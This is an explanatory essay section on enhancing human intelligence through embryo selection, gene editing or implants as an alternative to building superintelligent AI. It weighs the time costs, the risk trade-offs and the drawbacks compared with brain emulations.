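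### Smarter people instead of smarter machines

Another way to get more intelligence is to enhance people's own. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares support this, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, their ban has no end date, but they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after genetically engineered geniuses have helped to make it safe. Some of Bostrom's LessWrong readers also preferred human enhancement to building AI, since cleverer researchers could work on ageing as well as safety.

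The most practical method at present is embryo selection. Parents using IVF create several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the parents choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. A rough formula for the average gain in IQ points is:

G = 7.5 × i × ρ

Here 7.5 is roughly how much siblings differ genetically, i is how far the best of a group is above its average, and ρ is the accuracy of the prediction. For ten embryos i is about 1.54, so a perfect prediction would add about 11.5 points, the figure that Carl Shulman and Bostrom published in 2014. If all children in a group gained that much, IQs above 145 would be about nine times as common among them. Real predictions are much less accurate, and in 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of only about 2.5 points.

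Larger gains in intelligence would need methods that nobody has shown to work in people. Biologists have grown mouse eggs from stem cells, and if they could do this safely with human cells, they could select embryos over several generations in the laboratory before a child was born. Gene editing is harder, because intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects. It is also illegal in many countries, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years after he edited embryos that became babies. Editing an adult's genes would require reaching a large share of the brain's cells. Brain implants might help some patients, but Astral Codex Ten notes that having a calculator implanted isn't much better than holding one.

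All the methods that start with an embryo are slow, because the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train. About 1.5 billion people would die in that time. If we count only people alive today, a simple calculation suggests the plan would be worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from AI by at least about 18 percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares consider disaster almost certain, so the plan could easily be worthwhile on their view. Someone who puts the risk at 10% couldn't justify it unless they also counted future generations.

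Smarter people might also recreate the danger. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) observes that humans have existed for about 300,000 years but gained most of their ability to destroy themselves in the last hundred. It concludes that such risks are a predictable result of general intelligence. One species is very little evidence for a general rule, and people used the same intelligence to eradicate smallpox. But the physicists who built the atomic bomb were among the cleverest people of their time, so intelligence alone doesn't stop people from making dangerous things.

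Enhanced people would still be easier to live with than a superintelligence. They would have human bodies and upbringings, and they couldn't copy themselves. Each new generation would take decades, which would give everyone else time to notice problems. Brain emulations, which are copies of human minds running on computers, would lack most of those advantages. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists a "second transition" among the drawbacks of emulation, because a world that had survived the arrival of emulations might still have to survive the arrival of AI. Biological enhancement would have a similar problem if it went as Yudkowsky and Soares want, because the enhanced researchers would eventually build a superintelligence and everyone else would have to trust their judgment that it was safe.
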